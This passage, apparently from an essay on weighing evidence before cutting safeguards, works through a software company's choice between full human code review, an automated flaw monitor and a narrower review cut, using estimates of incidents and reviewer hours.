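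Requiring strong evidence before a cut can also do harm. Waking patients unnecessarily is associated with delirium and weakened immunity, so a hospital that waits five years for perfect evidence may harm people in the meantime. Delay is much less harmful if the institution can install the monitor right away and keep the full check while it gathers evidence. At the software company, adding the monitor prevents 1.5 incidents a year and doesn't require approving the cut. Delaying the cut uses 300 hours of review a week, which is a real loss but easy to measure and stop.

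On these figures, the company should reject the proposal and try a narrower one. Suppose a fifth of all changes touch customer data or access permissions, and these contain 90 of the 100 flaws the monitor can't detect and 80 of the 400 it can detect. People could review all of those changes and one in ten of the rest. This would save 240 hours a week, compared with 300 under the original proposal. The company could expect about 4.4 incidents a year, compared with 5.0 under the old arrangement and 3.5 with full review and the monitor.

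Keeping full review would then take 12,000 hours a year to prevent roughly one more incident. If an incident usually means an hour offline, the narrower cut is probably worth making. If an incident could expose thousands of people's medical records, the company should probably keep the reviewers. The estimate assumes that 90 of the 100 undetectable flaws are where the company expects them, so the company should also test the narrower cut side by side with full review.
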